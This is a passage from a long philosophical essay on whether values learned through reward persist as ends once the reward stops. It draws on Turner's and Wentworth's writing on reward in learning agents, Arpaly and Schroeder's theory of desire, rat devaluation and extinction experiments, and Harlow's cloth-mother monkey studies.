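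Planning with a reward function also differs from planning to get reward. A reward function is a rule for computing how much reward each situation earns. Suppose a robot imagines several futures and scores each one by how much litter is in the bin. In one future, somebody has rewired the robot so that its reward signal is always at the maximum. That future gets a low score because the litter is still on the floor. But if the robot instead scores each future by the reward signal it expects to receive, the same future gets the highest possible score. The robot plans with a reward function in both cases, but reward is its end only in the second.

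Some argue that people do plan for reward but estimate it badly, by imagining a few vivid outcomes and roughly averaging how good each one feels. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give its user a lifetime of wonderful but illusory experiences. On this account, a father refuses to enter the machine because he keeps thinking of his abandoned children, and that thought outweighs the bliss. This may be true of some fathers, but bad estimates can be used to explain almost any refusal after the fact. The account also implies that people should want the machine more as they think more clearly, yet many clear-headed people still refuse it.

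If the boy did want reward, then singing was a means to it, as premise 3 requires. But this makes premise 4, that people now value such things for their own sake, harder to believe. If he still wants only reward and sings to get it, then singing is still a means, and his desire to sing is not a leftover. It would be a leftover only if he still wanted to sing when he no longer expected any reward from it, and by then reward would not be his only end.

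### Reward as a cause

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that reward usually shapes a learner without becoming what the learner wants. He gives the example of someone going out for pizza. The taste of the first bite triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the thought that it would be fun to see friends, that the pizza shop is nearby or that it's time to get out one's wallet. None of these thoughts is about reward, so strengthening them doesn't make the person care about reward. If the person had gone out thinking that pizza would activate their reward circuitry, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought, and after enough such evenings they might come to want reward for its own sake.

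Thinking about reward is the most direct way for an agent to meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, but an agent can also meet it without representing reward at all.

Turner thinks the word "reward" is misleading and suggests replacing it with "cognition-updater". Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in the bin, and each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do so. Later, the robot works out what the button does. It could press the button itself, but this would only make it more likely to press it again, and nothing in its training has made it want that. If it wants rubbish in bins, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because it wouldn't pick up any rubbish if it ended up pressing the button all day. People who refuse heroin for the sake of their children reason similarly.

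Turner argues that training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for organisms that spread their genes without making this people's aim. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours a robot that wants red objects as much as one that wants reward.

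Some theorems guarantee that certain learners will end up behaving in whatever way earns the most reward, but only under conditions that the real world doesn't meet. Turner uses the example of cocaine to show why these theorems don't apply to people. One kind of learner keeps a table of values and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to the ones before it, as with the light, the tone and the juice. Under the theorems' conditions, if cocaine were rewarding enough, its value would spread back step by step to the situation of a man on the other side of the world, who would then set off to find the drug. But some of these theorems require the agent to try every action at least once, and an agent that did so in the real world would soon kill itself.

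Byrnes's indifference to cocaine supports a similar point without the mathematics. It bears on premise 3 because news can make something useful as well as useless. If Yudkowsky's shopper hears that another supermarket still has chocolate, he'll pick up the car keys again. Likewise, if Byrnes wanted reward above all, learning that cocaine supplies it should have made cocaine attractive to him. A hedonist could reply that Byrnes also knows about addiction and prison. But people who want something and fear its consequences usually feel torn, and Byrnes reports feeling nothing much. This is only one man's introspection, and Byrnes doesn't think people are indifferent to reward. He thinks almost everyone has some desire to feel good, along with other desires.

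Turner makes a larger concession in a footnote. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. If pleasure were the same thing as the reward signal, most people would then fail his own test, at least for pizza. He doesn't think the two are the same, though he admits he doesn't know how they are related. He expects intelligent learners to care about reward to some extent, but less than they care about other things.

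In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE. These methods make an action more likely when it leads to high reward, and they don't build a model of the world to plan with. People do, so strictly speaking the argument doesn't cover them. Turner had already written that he thought the main lessons applied more generally, but that the learning method might affect what a learner comes to want. In his view, the method doesn't affect the more basic point that reward works by changing the learner.

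Gwern thinks that the argument fails even within these limits. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network without memory, trained with REINFORCE, learns to choose the left lever. If the experimenter ends the training and then moves the reward to the right lever, the network will keep choosing left forever. Now suppose that the network receives a record of its past rewards, and that the experimenter moves the reward between the levers from time to time during training. If the reward moves again after training ends, this network chooses the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then switches. REINFORCE does no planning, but it has produced a network that follows the reward from one lever to the other.

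This is a good objection to the claim that such methods never produce agents that pursue reward. It is weaker in the boy's case. The second network had a record of its rewards, and its training penalised any fixed preference for one lever. The boy has at most a feeling of pleasure to go by, and his mother's delight doesn't switch every few weeks from singing to some other activity.

If reward shaped the boy without being his goal, then it reinforced his singing, but he never sang as a means to reward. His love of singing is a leftover only in the weak sense that it exists because singing used to lead to a reward signal. He may also have sung to please his mother, in which case singing was once a means to her pleasure rather than to reward.

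### Reward as evidence

People often say that they thought they wanted something, tried it and were disappointed. In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell take such remarks literally. They point out that a reinforcement learner can adapt its behaviour without having beliefs about anything, whereas people who talk like this have beliefs about their own values and can discover that these beliefs are wrong. Facts about the world don't seem to settle what anyone should value, so it is puzzling what the evidence for such beliefs could be. Wentworth and Lorell propose that it is reward.

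Their example is escamoles, a Mexican dish. A diner tries some, enjoys them and concludes that he values them. Then someone tells him that they are ant larvae, and his disgust lowers his estimate of how much he values them. When he hears that they are healthy, his estimate rises again without any reward signal, because he already believes that he values health. Finally, he reflects that he is built to recoil from eating insects, which makes his disgust poor evidence of what he values, so he partly undoes the reduction it caused.

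Ordinary probability theory reproduces this last step. Suppose the diner starts out thinking that there is a 0.5 probability that he values escamoles. He assumes that he would feel disgust with probability 0.2 if he valued them and 0.8 if he did not. When he feels disgust, the probability that he values them falls to:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

Then he remembers his built-in aversion to insects, which made disgust likely either way. He revises the two figures to 0.6 and 0.9, and the same calculation now gives 0.4, so the aversion explains away much of the disgust but not all of it.

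On this view, the boy's rewards were evidence that he valued singing. Singing was not a means to those rewards, just as a fever is not a means to a high thermometer reading. If he still believes that he values singing after the rewards have stopped, he may be right, or his belief may be out of date. An out-of-date belief is a kind of leftover, but it is a mistaken belief about his values, not itself a value.

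There must then be something that makes the belief right or wrong. In a sequel, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell say that a person has values to the extent that one consistent set of values compactly summarizes many of that person's reward signals. They compare this to the way many books and films consistently depict the same fictional boy. They accept that human reward signals might have no such summary, in which case the beliefs would be about nothing.

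A reader of the sequel objected that this equates value with reward. Rats that dislike very salty food start to like it when they are short of salt. Their rewards change, but it seems more natural to say that they valued a healthy salt balance all along. Wentworth and Lorell's account can allow for this view, because a constant concern for balance may be the more compact summary of their rewards.

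Drugs are a harder case. Wentworth and Lorell think that someone who feels a drug rush should conclude that the drug has interfered with the evidence, just as someone whose television screen turns half blue should blame the television. But another comment points out that some users say they love the drug and accept the rush as evidence. How they interpret the rush seems to depend on whether they already like the idea of taking the drug. If so, people need some other way to decide which rewards to trust.

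Reward might also be both evidence of a value and a cause of it. When the boy's mother smiles at his singing, he may be finding out what he values or starting to value something new, and it is hard to see how he could tell which.

### Reward as part of what it is to want something

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to want something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. The philosopher Warren Quinn objected with the example of a man who turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from this and can't say why he does it. Like the woman who reaches for her phone in the cinema, he has the disposition, but he doesn't seem to want anything.

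Arpaly and Schroeder look for whatever normally causes people to act on their desires, and identify desires with states of the brain's reward system. In their theory, to want something for its own sake is to "constitute" it as a reward, and a reward is anything that triggers a particular kind of learning. Pober retells their example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer. Juan steps back in time with his partner, she smiles, and his brain releases a signal that makes him more likely to step that way again. On their theory, this means Juan wanted the smile, probably as an instance of something he wants for its own sake, such as her approval.

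If this theory is right, premise 3 misdescribes how rewards relate to desires. Once singing itself drives the boy's learning in the right way, he wants to sing for its own sake. Being a reward is not a further result of singing that he might have been after. At first, he may have sung only to delight his mother, but then singing was a means to her delight, not to reward.

A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *In Praise of Desire*, the book in which Arpaly and Schroeder set out the theory, objects that the theory is a kind of psychological egoism, because it implies that reward for the agent drives every action. This objection seems to repeat the mistake of the cynic who thinks a mother helps her son for the sake of her own feelings. On Arpaly and Schroeder's reading, Huckleberry Finn protects Jim from the slave-catchers because he wants everyone to be treated with respect. That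 is what he wants, even if his reward system explains why he wants it. A more serious worry, which the reviewer also raises, is that some desires may come from judgements about what is best rather than from the reward system.

The theory also implies that a creature that could not move or feel would still have desires if it learned in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this implication is likely to seem outlandish. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether the brain systems Schroeder identified compute reward.

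Pober accepts the general approach but thinks that Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong part of the reward system. The system tracks both the reward it is receiving and the reward it expects. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the states that track received reward, while Pober identifies them with the states that track expected reward. In his first example, Marge has never eaten frogs' legs and believes she'll hate them, but she tries some out of politeness and loves them. In his second, Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. Decades later he buys one, unwraps it with his mouth watering, and finds it much too sweet. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, Marge wanted frogs' legs all along, or at least something they provide, and Homer didn't really want the Milky Way. Pober thinks it is more natural to say that Marge formed a new desire when she tasted the frogs' legs and that Homer wanted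 the Milky Way very much.

Pober's main argument is that a desire has to come before the action it causes, but people receive a reward only after they have acted. In an experiment he describes, monkeys learned to get apple juice by pressing a lever when a light came on. Early on, their dopamine neurons responded to the arrival of the juice, but later they responded to the light. Only the response to the light came early enough to make the monkeys press the lever. Pober concludes that wanting something means that one's reward system expects it to be rewarding, and that believing it will be rewarding is not enough. This fits Byrnes's attitude to cocaine.

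Arpaly and Schroeder considered this option and rejected it because predictions can be true or false, while desires cannot. Pober replies that someone can both believe and want that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. The belief and the desire have the same content, but one should treat them differently. If the day turns out grey, the person should give up the belief, but if they had a machine that controlled the weather, they should use it to satisfy the desire.

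The choice between the two theories affects what counts as a leftover. If wanting something consists in its being rewarding when you get it, no desire can outlive its reward. On this view, Homer stopped wanting Milky Ways when they stopped being rewarding, even though he didn't know it. If wanting consists in expecting reward, his desire did outlive the reward, and lasted until a disappointing bite corrected his expectation. An addict's desire could outlive its reward for much longer, because addictive drugs keep the reward system predicting more reward than they deliver. Arpaly and Schroeder describe this effect as a force added to the addict's desire, which makes the addict less blameworthy, but Pober considers it part of the desire. Even on Pober's theory, a desire that outlives its reward need never have been a means to it. Homer, for example, wanted the chocolate as a child because he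 liked how it tasted.

### Functions without aims

A defender of premise 3 can reply that "instrumental" doesn't have to refer to anyone's aims. The heart pumps blood to keep the body alive, although hearts don't have aims. Some philosophers define desires as states whose biological function is to produce actions, even if they don't always do so. The boy's learning system strengthened his love of singing because it led to reward, so that love could be instrumental in this sense, whatever he was trying to do.

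Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, offers a way to make this more precise, although she thinks it is incomplete. Reward roughly corresponds to intrinsic value, and instrumental value roughly corresponds to a Q-value, which is like the stored estimate V(s) but for taking a particular action in a situation. Ordering ice cream, for example, has a high Q-value but brings little reward in itself. By this standard, an action can be instrumental even if the person taking it has never thought about reward.

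Some values may not fit into either category. Aronowitz imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish home and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes or feels that it matters whether she keeps meat and dairy apart. But when she plans a meal, she still asks whether to have meat or dairy, and she may end up with a different dinner than if she had asked whether to have something spicy. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values parts of her religious life. One could also say that she has only kept a habit of sorting food. In either case, her old commitment still shapes how she divides up her options, and neither the rewards she receives nor her estimates of future reward would reveal it.

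The appeal to functions does support a version of premise 3, but that version is about the learning system and adds little to premises 1 and 2. It also doesn't show that the boy ever wanted to sing as a means to reward, or that he has a reason to give up singing if it stops leading to reward. Parental love probably evolved because it helped people spread their genes, but a couple who love their adopted daughter aren't making a mistake about what they want.

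The same reasoning applies to the innate circuits. If a love of singing is instrumental because it led to reward, then a taste for sugar is instrumental because it helped people's ancestors survive and have children. Innate likings would then be instrumental too, and reward would no longer be the end that everything else serves. A defender of the claim could avoid this by counting only the functions that values acquire through a person's own learning. The claim would then be testable, because a learning system that works properly should stop maintaining a value once it no longer leads to reward.

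## Experiments on whether a learned want outlives its reward

According to premise 4, people now value for their own sake the things they learned to value through reward. Most people would say this of their friends and their honesty, but they rarely find out what they would do if honesty stopped bringing rewards. Psychologists can create a similar situation for a rat by spoiling the food it has learned to work for.

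### Pressing a lever for a light

In the basic experiment, a light comes on just before a rat gets food. After many pairings, the experimenters stop the food and give the rat a lever that only switches on the light. Rats press it repeatedly. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement because the light, whose appeal the rats had to learn, now strengthens a new action.

This doesn't show that the light is an end. The rat may press the lever because food has always followed the light and it expects food again. The light would then be a means, like the shopper's car keys. Rigoli explains how a devaluation test separates the two possibilities. If the experimenters make the food worthless before they introduce the lever, a rat that wants the light only as a means to food should ignore the lever, while a rat that wants the light itself should press it.

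Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, taught rats that a visual cue came before sugar water. They then paired the sugar water with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. When the rats later got a lever that produced the cue, they still pressed it.

The rats in Parkinson's experiment can't have been pressing the lever for the cue out of habit, because the lever was new and they began pressing it after the sugar had lost its appeal. The rats in *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), by contrast, may only have had a habit. They had practised pressing a particular lever at each of several signals to get sucrose pellets, and they kept pressing the right levers just as much after the experimenters had paired the pellets with illness.

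Burke, Franz and colleagues, in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations* (2007), repeated the test with flavoured sugar pellets. One group of rats ate the pellets for ten minutes and were then injected with lithium chloride. A comparison group got the same pellets and injections, but on separate days. Within two or three sessions, the first group refused the pellets. The experimenters then removed the food cup from the test chamber and gave all the rats a lever and a chain. One produced one second of the cue that had preceded the pellets, and the other produced a control cue. Over three half-hour sessions, the rats worked more for the pellet cue (p = 0.043, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4 times in 100), and this preference did not detectably differ between the two groups.

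That experiment used only eleven rats, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. *Amphetamine-induced enhancement of responding for conditioned reward in rats* (Gerdjikov, Baker and Beninger, 2010) describes a larger one in which the cue was three seconds of darkness. Rats that had learned to expect food after the darkness preferred the lever that produced it. A control group that had experienced the darkness without food showed no such preference, which is evidence against the explanation that rats, being nocturnal, may just like the dark. In a group of 27, pairing the food with illness made no statistically significant difference to how much the rats pressed (p = 0.11). All three experiments could have missed a partial loss of interest. But the rats kept working for the cue, and they should have stopped altogether if it had been purely a means to food.

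Only some responses to a cue survive in this way. When a cue signals food, some rats approach the cue and others go to where the food will arrive. In *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (2015), 48 rats learned that a cue came before sucrose. After the experimenters paired the sucrose with illness, approaching the cue persisted, but going to the food site did not. The same training can therefore leave one rat with a lasting attachment to the cue and another with little more than an expectation of food.

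### Two reasons to want the same cue

Burke and colleagues also asked whether a cue is worth working for because it brings a particular food to mind or because it produces a general sense that something good is coming. They separated the two possibilities with a version of blocking, the effect in which a lamp gains no value because a bell already predicts the juice.

First, the rats learned that one light came before banana pellets and another before grape pellets, which they liked equally. (The flavours varied from rat to rat.) The experimenters then added a sound to each light and gave banana pellets after both combinations. The sound added to the banana light predicted nothing new, while the one added to the grape light predicted a different flavour but no better food than the rats already expected. This second sound should therefore have become a sign of banana pellets without acquiring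 any general good feeling.

The five rats trained this way worked for the second sound about as much as for an ordinary cue, and clearly more than for the first sound. But in a related experiment that Burke and colleagues mention, rats stopped working entirely for a sound of this kind once the pellets were spoiled, so the sound was only a means to the pellets.

This result also weakens an objection to the experiments on spoiled food, which is that Burke's rats learned to dislike the pellets while in their home cages and so may still have expected good pellets in the test chamber. If so, they should have kept working for the sound that only signaled the pellets. They did not, which suggests that they applied what they had learned at home.

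The two kinds of wanting also depend on partly different areas of the brain. *The associative basis of conditioned reinforcement* (Burke, 2009) found that damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes, impaired rats' work for cues that called up only a particular food, but not for cues that called up a general good feeling. Damage to the basolateral amygdala abolished both. Byrnes suspects that the brain has no built-in distinction between means and ends. These experiments suggest that the brain keeps at least two records of a cue, one of what the cue leads to and one of how good it is, and that only the second outlives the food.

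A hedonist could reply that the rats wanted the cue only as a means to a good feeling. Spoiling the food can't settle this, because the cue may still produce a pleasant feeling when the food is no longer worth eating. The experiments do show that rats can keep working for a cue after it stops being a means to food worth eating.

### Cues further from the food

Most things people care about are much further removed from food than a light that comes on just before it. Experiments on second-order conditioning add another step between the cue and the food. In a 1980 study by the psychologist Robert Rescorla, as Rigoli describes it, animals first learned that a visual cue came before food. They then learned, without any food, that a tone came before the visual cue. When the experimenters devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the visual cue but continued to respond to the tone.

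Simple stored values would not produce this pattern. In the juice example, spoiling the juice in another room changed neither cue's value, whereas a planner would have lowered both. Rescorla's animals seem to have kept track of why the visual cue was good but not why the tone was. When full, the rats that Dayan describes similarly cut back on the action closest to the food but not on the one before that.

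Ross Rizley and Rescorla had found a comparable effect with fear in 1972. Their rats learned that one signal came before an electric shock, and then that a second signal came before the first. The experimenters presented the first signal without the shock until the rats stopped fearing it, but the rats still feared the second. This result fits simple stored values better, because the rats hadn't met the second signal while the first was becoming harmless and so had no chance to revise the second signal's value. They knew that the second signal led to the first and that the first was now harmless, but they hadn't put the two facts together.

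Rigoli thinks a cue next to the food is partly a means and partly an end, which is why animals work for it after the food has lost its value but no longer respond to it in other ways. He thinks a cue two steps away is only an end. This is plausible but goes a little beyond the evidence. An animal can respond to a tone without wanting it, and Rigoli notes that nobody has tested whether animals would work for the more distant cue after its food had lost its value. The rats that feared the second signal might also have stopped fearing it after a few more pairings with the harmless first signal. Their fear would then have been an out-of-date estimate rather than a lasting aversion.

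### Full rats and salty water

A devaluation test works only if the animal knows that the outcome has become worthless. In a 1992 experiment by Bernard Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Balleine then fed some of them until they were full and tested all of them with a lever that no longer produced food. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When pressing produced food again, the full rats stopped after a few trials.

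The full rats seem to have pressed the lever because they still expected the food to be good. They had only ever eaten it when hungry, and they stopped pressing once they had tasted it when full. So their pressing doesn't pass the persistence test. The rats that had fallen ill, by contrast, had come to refuse the food before they ever worked for its cue.

Even the full rats had some sense that they didn't want the food. They pressed the lever but mostly didn't open the flap in front of the food. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes imagines them setting off towards the food, losing interest as they got close, and later noticing the lever and starting again.

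The other half of that title refers to an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge, whose rats had never been short of salt. From time to time, a small metal stick came out of the cage wall, accompanied by a sound. Eight seconds later it withdrew, and a device squirted water about as salty as the Dead Sea into the rat's mouth. The rats soon learned to dread the stick, and one of them pressed itself against the opposite wall. Robinson and Berridge then injected them with chemicals that made their bodies react as if they were badly short of salt. The next time the stick appeared, without any salt water, the rats ran to it and gnawed it.

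Like the rats that suddenly preferred a flavour paired with salt, these rats changed their behaviour without tasting any salt in their new condition. The temporal-difference rule can't explain this. The model in *Reward Bases* (2024) can reproduce this instant change by storing a separate estimate for each type of reward and weighting each one by the body's present needs. Suppose the stick predicts 5 units of salt, and salt has a weight of −2 when the body has plenty and +2 when it is short. The stick's value is −10 before the injection and +10 immediately afterwards, although the rat has learned nothing new about the stick.

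A want of this kind can't become a leftover as long as it changes with the need it serves. Brain measurements also provide evidence of this link. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that a food cue triggered less dopamine release as soon as rats had eaten their fill, before they had encountered the cue and the food together again.

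But Balleine's rats could not adjust their pressing in this way. Like Dayan, Byrnes thinks it matters how close the outcome is. The salt water arrived at the moment the stick withdrew, whereas a rat that pressed the lever still had to walk to the food and open the flap. He thinks specific predictions such as "salt is coming" reach the innate circuits only when the outcome is a few seconds or steps away, while a general rating of "good" can spread to much earlier steps. A man's heart races when his crush is about to walk into the room. If she has told him to get a job first, two months later he may spell-check a cover letter for her sake without that feeling, although the task still seems worth doing.

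If Byrnes is right, the wants most likely to outlast their reward are those furthest from any innate reward, as Rescorla's result with the tone also suggests. Most human values are many steps removed from innate rewards such as sugar or salt. But people can reason across many steps, which rats do badly, so someone may realise that a career no longer serves the family it was meant to support without experiencing each step again. When people stop to think, which they often don't, distance from reward probably matters less.

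### When the food stops coming

Spoiling the food corresponds to the miser's loss of appetite. The other way to break the link is extinction, in which the cue is presented repeatedly without food, as if the government had withdrawn the banknotes. Rigoli reports that animals gradually stop working for a cue during extinction, so most cues don't seem to become ends that last regardless of what follows them.

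How long this takes varies. In Gerdjikov and colleagues' main experiment, 36 rats had half an hour a day in which they could press a lever to produce the darkness, and on the fourth day without food they still clearly preferred that lever. The experimenters had given the rats varying doses of amphetamine, which increased the pressing on the first day but had no significant effect later. They had also made the cue unusually durable by following only a third of the dark periods with food in the last three of the four training sessions, so the rats were already used to darkness without food.

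Gerdjikov and colleagues suggest that an expectation of food may have driven the rats' early pressing and then faded, while a more automatic tendency to press kept them going afterwards. If so, the pressing that remained on the fourth day was closer to a leftover action than a leftover value. They tried to confirm this by spoiling the food, but the results were inconclusive.

Extinction doesn't necessarily erase what an animal has learned. Suppose a rat learns in one chamber that a tone comes before a shock, then hears the tone without the shock in a second chamber until it shows no fear. If it hears the tone in a third chamber, the fear often comes back. Researchers usually call this renewal, though Rigoli calls it "reinstatement". The fear can also return with time alone, which some researchers explain by treating a later time as a new context. The rat seems to have learned that the tone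 was harmless in the second chamber at that time, without losing its earlier belief that the tone is dangerous.

This differs from the temporal-difference rule, in which the stored value falls to 0 and the old value is lost. It also complicates the persistence test, since a want that seems to have disappeared may only be inactive. A man who gave up gambling after years of losses might think he no longer cared about it, then feel the urge to gamble again in a seaside arcade. However, most of the evidence concerns automatic responses such as fear. Rigoli says that whether the desire to produce a cue returns in the same way remains an open question.

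Rigoli cites a large body of research in which people acquire their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and mostly keep them as adults. These values might last because they have become independent of reward, or because they are still rewarded. Adults who value honesty, for example, usually live among people who approve of it and dislike liars, so their honesty has never gone through anything like extinction.

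### From a light to a way of life

The experiments use lights, tones and levers, while the leftover argument is about things like friendship and generosity. Learning can at least attach value to more than signs of food. Rigoli describes a gambling experiment in which people avoided options whose payouts came with a cue previously paired with punishment. Animals also prefer options that produce a signal of safety from shock. This could matter for human values, because many people, like Allport's young mother, first behave well to avoid trouble. But nobody has yet shown that the animals want the safety signal itself rather than the safety.

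Abstract values raise a further difficulty because no single light or tone precedes the reward. Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, proposes that the brain infers such values. An "ultimate value" is a general rule that would produce innately good experiences, such as social esteem, across many contexts, whereas a light or tone predicts them only in some.

In Rigoli's example, Alexander the Great chooses whether to devote his life to conquest, philosophy or luxury. Each choice would lead him to act differently in different places. The table gives Rigoli's invented probabilities that each action is rewarding, and an average that assumes Alexander is equally likely to be in each place.

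| Ultimate value | On the battlefield | In the palace | In the public square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | Charge the enemy: 0.9 | Rally the nobles: 0.4 | Parade: 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Philosophy | Flee: 0.2 | Talk to philosophers: 0.4 | Talk to philosophers: 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Luxury | Flee: 0.2 | Drink: 0.6 | Court women: 0.3 | 0.37 |

The brain then works backwards, taking reward as given and calculating how probable each ultimate value is. Each value's probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by its average. If all three start out equally probable, conquest ends up at 0.5 and the others at 0.25 each. In Rigoli's own illustration, conquest gets 0.7, luxury 0.2 and philosophy 0.1, so Alexander chooses conquest either way.

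According to the theory, he then pursues conquest everywhere as an end in itself. He rallies the nobles in the palace, although drinking there would be more rewarding. If this is right, his love of conquest closely fits the definition of a leftover, because he adopted it for its expected rewards and now pursues it regardless of them.

However, the calculation only explains why he adopts conquest. If his soldiers stopped admiring him and parades became humiliating, and his brain repeated the calculation with the new probabilities, conquest would no longer rank first and he might take up philosophy. The theory assumes that the chosen value becomes an end, but premise 4 needs evidence that this happens.

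In the 2026 review, Rigoli describes a similar process on a smaller scale. Someone who wins approval by going to religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to their parents may come to like all three. Their brain may then infer that all three involve respect for tradition, and the person may begin to pursue respect for tradition where nobody has ever rewarded it. Rigoli calls this explanation speculative and says researchers have yet to test it.

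Nobody seems to have run a devaluation test on values such as generosity or respect for tradition. To test generosity, researchers would need people who had learned to be generous because others praised them for it, and a way to make praise worthless to them without changing much else. No injection devalues praise as lithium chloride devalues sugar. Observing whether people give anonymously would not be enough, because anonymity withholds praise without making people stop wanting it, and a few unpraised gifts would probably not undo the effect of twenty years of approval. The researchers would also need to know that praise had taught these people to be generous, since a child can also learn generosity by copying a parent or following an instruction to share.

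## Values whose objects trigger reward themselves

Some people may become generous without needing praise, because they enjoy seeing others happy. A child who learned to give this way could stop caring about praise and remain just as generous. Reward would still have taught her to give, but she would not have started giving in order to get something else.

In premise 2, the things people learned to value "led to" reward, a phrase that covers both the light and the juice in the earlier example. Values that resemble the light could be leftovers, like the miser's love of money, but values that resemble the juice were never a step towards anything further, because the juice sets off the reward circuitry itself. It therefore matters how many human values resemble the juice.

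### Sweetness and pain

Early learning theorists such as Hull thought that sweetness was rewarding only if it reduced a drive such as hunger. As *Responsiveness and Reliability of a Sipping Device to Measure Motivation* recounts, Sheffield, Roby and Campbell showed otherwise by rewarding rats with a sweet taste that had virtually no food value. In another experiment, hungry and well-fed rats pressed a bar for saccharin at similar rates.

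*The Influence of Taste Liking* reports that newborn babies make different faces at sweet, sour and bitter liquids, and that their sucking matches their faces. An adult rat might like sweetness because sweet things have fed it in the past, but newborns have had almost no chance to learn this.

Sugar produces a second reward through the gut. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* describes mice that could drink either sugar or an equally sweet, calorie-free liquid and came to prefer the sugar within 48 hours. When researchers silenced the nerve cells that carry the gut's signals to the brain, mice no longer developed this preference, but sweetness still attracted them. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* reports that mice without sweet taste receptors can still learn to prefer sugar. So a mouse's liking for sweetness doesn't depend on sugar's effects after swallowing, although its preference for a particular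 drink may.

Pain is similar. In a comment below *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes points out that a runner training for a marathon might want to avoid stubbing a toe because the injury would slow them down. But people also want to avoid stubbing their toes because it hurts.

*Congenital absence of touch does not preclude normal cognitive and socioemotional development* (Mason, Reder and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman, called Kim in the paper, who was born unable to feel touch, temperature or pain on her skin. In a school cookery class she held a pizza pan straight from the oven without discomfort, and noticed the blisters only hours later. A few people, like Kim, have good reason to avoid burns only because of the damage burns do to them. Most people would also want the pain of a burn to stop, even if a doctor assured them that it would leave no mark.

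### Milk and cloth

In early 2026, a baby macaque called Punch became famous for his attachment to a toy orangutan. *A viral monkey, his plushie, and a 70-year-old experiment* (Nielsen, 2026) explains that keepers at a Japanese zoo gave him the toy after his mother abandoned him. The toy had never fed him, so his attachment would have puzzled many psychologists of the 1950s. They thought that a baby has a few basic drives, such as hunger and thirst, and comes to love its mother because she satisfies them. On that theory, love for one's mother is one of the first instrumental leftovers a person acquires.

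The psychologist Harry Harlow tested the theory on eight newborn macaques. Each monkey lived with two artificial mothers, one made from a block of wood covered with sponge rubber and terry cloth, and the other from wire mesh (Harlow, 1958, *The Nature of Love*). Both were warm. Four of the monkeys got their milk from the cloth mother and four from the wire one.

Both groups of monkeys spent far more time on the cloth mother throughout 165 days of testing. If love came from feeding, the monkeys that fed from the wire mother should have grown attached to her. But they became less interested in her as they got older, even though they had gotten more and more milk from her.

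The monkeys also overwhelmingly ran to the cloth mother when they were afraid, whichever mother had fed them. The experimenters frightened them with a mechanical teddy bear that marched forward beating a drum (Harlow 1959, *Love in Infant Monkeys*). In a strange room, the monkeys used the cloth mother as a base from which to explore. Without her they often froze or ran about screaming, and the wire mother didn't help.

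Four other monkeys were tested without any milk. They grew up with no artificial mother and were already eating solid food when they got both a cloth and a wire one at 250 days old. At first they screamed and kept away, but within ten days they were spending about nine hours a day on the cloth mother and less than an hour and a half on the wire one. They never became as attached as the monkeys raised with a cloth mother, but feeding can't explain the attachment they did form.

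Harlow also argued from extinction. He wrote that wants animals learn through food fade fairly quickly when the food stops, whereas love for a mother lasts for life. He took the cloth mothers away from the first four monkeys when they were about five and a half months old, and found their attachment almost undiminished six months later. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the monkeys could hold her again in many of the tests, so the reward had become rare but hadn't stopped. In some later tests, Harlow put her under a clear plastic box. The monkeys were upset at first but soon played around the box, and they were much calmer than when she was absent. They evidently valued seeing her even when they couldn't touch her, at least for a few minutes at a time.

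The monkeys did have to learn what their mother looked like. One was born a month early, before Harlow's team had designed a face, so its mother's head was a plain wooden ball. After 180 days, the team gave this monkey two cloth mothers with painted faces. It turned both heads to the blank side whenever an experimenter turned them face forward, and later pulled the heads off. Macaques are unlikely to be born preferring a wooden ball to a face, so the monkey had probably learned to like the ball by clinging to the body underneath. If so, the softness was rewarding in itself, like the juice, and the monkey came to value the blank head by association, like the light.

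Softness may matter less to people. As a baby, Kim showed no interest in blankets or pillows, but she grew up with close family ties and has kept friends from school and college. Mason and colleagues think she recognised her parents' love from their gaze, movements and voices. Her history doesn't fit the feeding theory well either. She could not suck and was fed through a tube in her nose for about the first six months, yet doctors found her socially responsive at seven months. She is only one person, and the tube must have relieved any hunger she felt. But her case suggests that human babies can become attached in several innate ways, even without touch.

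### Distant aliens

Touch and taste affect one's own body, but another person's pain does not hurt the person who sees it, so it is less obvious how concern for others could be directly rewarding.

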